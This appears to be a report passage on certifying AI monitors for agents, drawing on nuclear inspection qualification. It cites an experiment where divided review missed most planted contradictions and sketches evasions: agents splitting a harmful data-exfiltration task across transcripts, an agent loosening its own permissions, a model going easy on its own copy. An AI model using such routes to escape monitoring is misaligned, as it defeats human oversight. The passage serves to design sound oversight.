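Inspectors get up to three tries a year at a test that requires finding at least 8 of 10 flaws, so one who finds 70% of flaws has a 76% chance of eventually passing. In *Calculating Inspector Probability of Detection Using Performance Demonstration Program Pass Rates*, Cumblidge and D'Agostino use the pass rates to estimate, conservatively, that inspectors detect about 75% to 85% of flaws in laboratory conditions.

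Only the test for one type of stress-corrosion crack has to be repeated every three years. Between 2011 and 2014, 63 of 110 inspectors using manual equipment passed this repeat test at the first attempt, a slightly lower share than among newcomers. A single failed retest is weak evidence that an inspector's skills have faded, because someone with a steady detection rate of 74% would fail an 8-of-10 test half the time.

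European nuclear plants mostly follow a method from ENIQ, the utilities' inspection network. Under its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), a panel of experts reviews a "technical justification", a written case that draws on physics, computer models, laboratory results and past experience. The panel usually combines this with practical trials. Annis and Gandossi explain that the assurance is usually qualitative because plants can rarely obtain enough realistic flaws for a statistical test.

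For AI monitors, test cases are much easier to produce, but little theory explains why a language model should catch a particular failure. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) likewise expects experiments to carry more weight than physical reasoning. It requires developers to freeze the software and recommends one blind trial in place of separate tests for procedure and operator. It also calls for qualification even when the software only gives a second opinion, because that opinion may influence the person. Qualification bodies consulted for *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* thought the European framework was flexible enough for such systems.

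A monitor does the work of both the procedure and the inspector, so it should have to pass the test used for procedures. Eight detections in ten trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is above about 49%. That may be tolerable for one inspector among many, but not for a monitor that runs in thousands of copies.

### Who keeps the test cases secret

In the United States, the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute keeps the test pieces and runs the tests. The ASME code sets no requirements for the organization that does this. ENIQ allows the certificate to come from an outside organization, a permanent independent unit inside the utility, or a panel assembled for one job. When regulations require the inspection, the certificate is only supporting evidence, and the regulator must give approval.

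ENIQ's secrecy rules require staff to lock away the test pieces and their drawings, cover identifying marks and watch candidates continuously. No data from a blind trial may leave the site, and ENIQ asks for particular care with equipment that has an electronic memory.

Testing an AI monitor that runs on its developer's servers would break that last rule, because it would send the developer the test cases. The certifier could run the monitor on its own computers, get a binding promise that the developer will keep none of the data, or use each case only once. The first option is the safest, but developers may refuse to hand over a model. Using each case only once would take a lot of work, because realistic seeded failures are hard to make.

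Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have much of the necessary skill, but Apollo has its own monitor and would have a conflict of interest in certifying a competing one. Pistillo and colleagues want a US government center, CAISSI, to set a standard for what companies must disclose about the work and review they hand to AI. That standard could specify which detection figures to publish, but someone would still have to run the tests.

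An administrator funded by the AI industry would probably be the quickest to set up. The nuclear industry's equivalent operates under a regulator that meets the testers every year and, in 1975, shut down every American boiling-water reactor for inspection after leaks. Without a regulator with similar powers, an industry-funded certifier would have little protection against pressure to pass its funders' products.

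### Changes that void the certificate

Under ENIQ's method, a certificate for a procedure or equipment can last indefinitely unless something relevant changes, while inspectors' certificates generally expire. Technical changes go back to the qualification body, but purely editorial ones don't have to. That distinction is hard to keep for a monitor's prompt, because even an editorial change could affect how the monitor behaves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models.

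| Change | Why the old results may not hold | Minimum response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New monitor model | Misses and false alarms can both change | Full test |
| New prompt, score scale or reasoning limit | Scores can shift at the same threshold | Rerun a sample, then a full test if results differ |
| New threshold | Fewer misses bring more false alarms, or the reverse | Recalculate from stored scores |
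| New agent model | It may fail in new ways | Test on failures in that agent's records |
| New tasks, tools or permissions | Failures and harmless work both change | Test the new kinds of case |
| Less complete logs | The monitor has less evidence | Full test |
| Agents or monitors divide the work differently | The evidence may be spread over several records | Full test, including failures that span records |

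American nuclear practice has a sensible shortcut for software updates. The administrator records the version it tested, and a revised version can requalify on a smaller set of flaws or through an analysis of what changed. Replacement equipment with the same manufacturer and model number needs no new test. That equipment rule would work for AI only if a model's name always referred to one fixed model, and a developer can update the model behind a name without telling anyone.

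A new agent model can void the certificate even if the monitor hasn't changed. Early ultrasonic rules for reactors drew on experience with fatigue cracks and had not been tested on the kinds of cracking that reactors later developed in service. Similarly, a monitor tested on careless deletions may miss an agent that quietly loosens its own permissions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works and many practitioners' records, found that improving one part of an agent system often doesn't improve the final outcome.

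An expiry date would also help, since a certifier may not hear of every change. Six months seems reasonable while developers replace models as often as they do now, though no experiment supports that figure.

### What one reviewer catches and five miss

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) tested what happens when several copies of a model share a review. The experiment used four long documents, including a fund prospectus and a software contract. Each contained four planted contradictions between distant sections. For example, one section of the contract capped a party's liability, while another removed the cap for data breaches.

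In one condition, a single model read the whole document. In the other, five copies of the model each reviewed different sections without being told that the document had been divided, and the system combined their reviews into one report. Fukui tested ten model configurations from six developers and ran the divided review 40 times for each. Another model scored the reports against an answer key.

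One configuration missed almost all the contradictions even when it read alone. The other nine missed 21% to 38% when they read alone and 74% to 100% when they shared the work. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning did best when sharing the work, but its detection rate still fell by two-thirds.

In the original runs, the section labels given to the five copies didn't match the documents. Fukui corrected the labels for two documents, placed the two halves of each contradiction with different copies, and repeated the test with Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning. Detection still fell from 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%) to 12 of 80 (15.0%), so the bad labels had not caused the original drop.

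Fukui chose contradictions that no copy could see in full, so some drop was inevitable. The experiment doesn't show that divided review is worse at finding errors within one section. The judge also read only the first 8,000 characters of each report and could have missed a contradiction mentioned later. Still, the drop is too large to ignore, and the finished reports showed little sign of it. In one run, the copies' private notes described how the contract's clauses combined to favor one party, but the final report flagged none of the four contradictions.

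Reviewing a contract differs from watching agents, but the same problem could arise when agents divide up a harmful task. One agent might copy customer records into a temporary folder, and another might upload the folder to a public site. A monitor that reads the two transcripts separately may find nothing wrong in either. A company therefore needs to test a certified monitor again, with failures of this kind, if it splits the monitor into several readers or divides an agent's job among several agents.

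Fukui argues that better models won't solve the problem and that at least one reader has to see everything. That seems right for a strict division like this one. A system that let the readers question one another, or gave one of them a summary of everything, might do much better, but the published comparison doesn't include those designs.

The false-alarm rate would be a poor early warning of this collapse. ENIQ suggests watching it in machine-learning inspection, because harmless cases are so common that problems should appear in that rate first. But with the work divided, four configurations raised no false alarms on clean documents, and three of them missed every contradiction.

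### Checking the monitor while it works

Airports test their screeners during ordinary shifts. Software occasionally adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was a test. This measures detection at close to the normal workload and gives screeners practice with targets they would otherwise almost never see. The operator has to keep adding new images, or screeners will learn to recognize the old ones.

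Clinical laboratories also receive test samples. For *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone sent disguised urine samples to 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. Error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The laboratories did better on samples they knew were tests.

A company can test a monitor by adding seeded failures to its live traffic. For a monitor that reads finished transcripts, testers edit a copy of a real transcript to include a failure and put it in the queue. For a monitor that blocks actions, they send a dangerous request that isn't connected to anything, so approving it does no harm. The cases should arrive at random times by the usual route. If people handle the monitor's flags, the same cases can also measure how well the monitor and the people together detect failures.

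Suppose a certificate puts detection at 90% for one kind of failure, and the company wants to notice a fall to 80%. A one-sided exact binomial test, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance of noticing the fall, needs 78 independent seeded failures. The rule is to suspend the certificate if the monitor misses 13 or more:

- If detection is still 90%, the chance of 13 or more misses is 4.5%.
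- If it has fallen to 80%, the chance is 81%.

Collecting 78 seeded failures at five a week takes about 16 weeks, and each kind of failure that the certificate covers separately needs its own 78. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 250 failures. These figures assume that the original 90% is known exactly. If it was also estimated from a sample, the 78 would rise to about 157 in each of the two samples.

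Repeating the test brings more false alarms. A company that ran it four times a year would have a 17% chance each year of at least one unjustified suspension. Checking the total after every seeded failure would make that chance much higher, unless the rule accounted for the repeated checks.

Large drops are far easier to detect. If the company raises an alarm whenever the monitor misses at least three of the week's five seeded failures, a monitor that still detects 90% of failures will trigger the alarm less than 1% of the time. One that detects only 15%, as in Fukui's rerun, will trigger it 97% of the time. But the seeded failures have to include some that span several records, or the monitor could pass every week while missing failures of that kind.

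### When monitor and agent share a developer

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. If the agent wrongly concludes that the user authorized a deletion, a monitor with the same training may agree. Apollo Research found correlated errors among Anthropic's models, which suggests the same risk. A model deliberately working against its overseers might also be lenient toward a copy of itself.

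Using another developer's model may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different developers.

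The developer also has good reasons to keep both models in-house. It can give its own monitor the agent's private reasoning and detailed logs, which it may not want to send to a competitor. A strong monitor that shares some of the agent's blind spots can catch more than a weak one with different blind spots.

Testing for mistakes that an agent and its monitor share would work better than requiring them to come from different developers. The certifier should collect the agent's own failures, because failures written by a third model might not expose these shared mistakes. It should then have people or outcome checks confirm the failures, and compare monitors from several developers on the same cases.

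### When people stop checking

If a certificate lapses, the company has to stop the agents or have people check them again. By then, those people may have lost the skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

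The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Other evidence suggests that some skills last longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next without the automation. Overseeing an agent is more like tracking and deciding than like flying by hand.

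Some loss of skill is acceptable if the monitor is better and stays available. People who click through prompts may have little skill to lose. The risk is greater for engineers and safety analysts, who would have to investigate when the monitor fails. A company could keep them in practice by giving them a regular share of unfiltered cases, including seeded failures. Their results would also keep the human baseline current, since the certificate's baseline comes from people who were still checking every day.

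### Would the law accept a monitor instead of a person?

In the European Union, an automated monitor could do much of the checking but could not be the only overseer of a high-risk system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design such systems so that "natural persons" can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

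Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. A company could plausibly let a monitor judge individual cases while trained people supervise the monitor and keep the power to intervene. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 will not determine whether a software company can replace its code reviewers.

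American law leaves more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they use outside assessors, but doesn't make them hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on developers' own safety plans and incident reports. No federal statute sets a general requirement for independent verification of AI monitors.

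Some lawmakers have tried to create the missing certifiers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. In Congress, the VET AI Act would have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidelines for independent evaluators.

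A certificate would not necessarily change who is responsible for a missed failure, either. In industrial inspection, Lloyd's Register's *Guidance Note for the Use of Machine Learning and AI in NDE* keeps qualified people and organizations responsible for the outcome, even when AI helps find the flaws.
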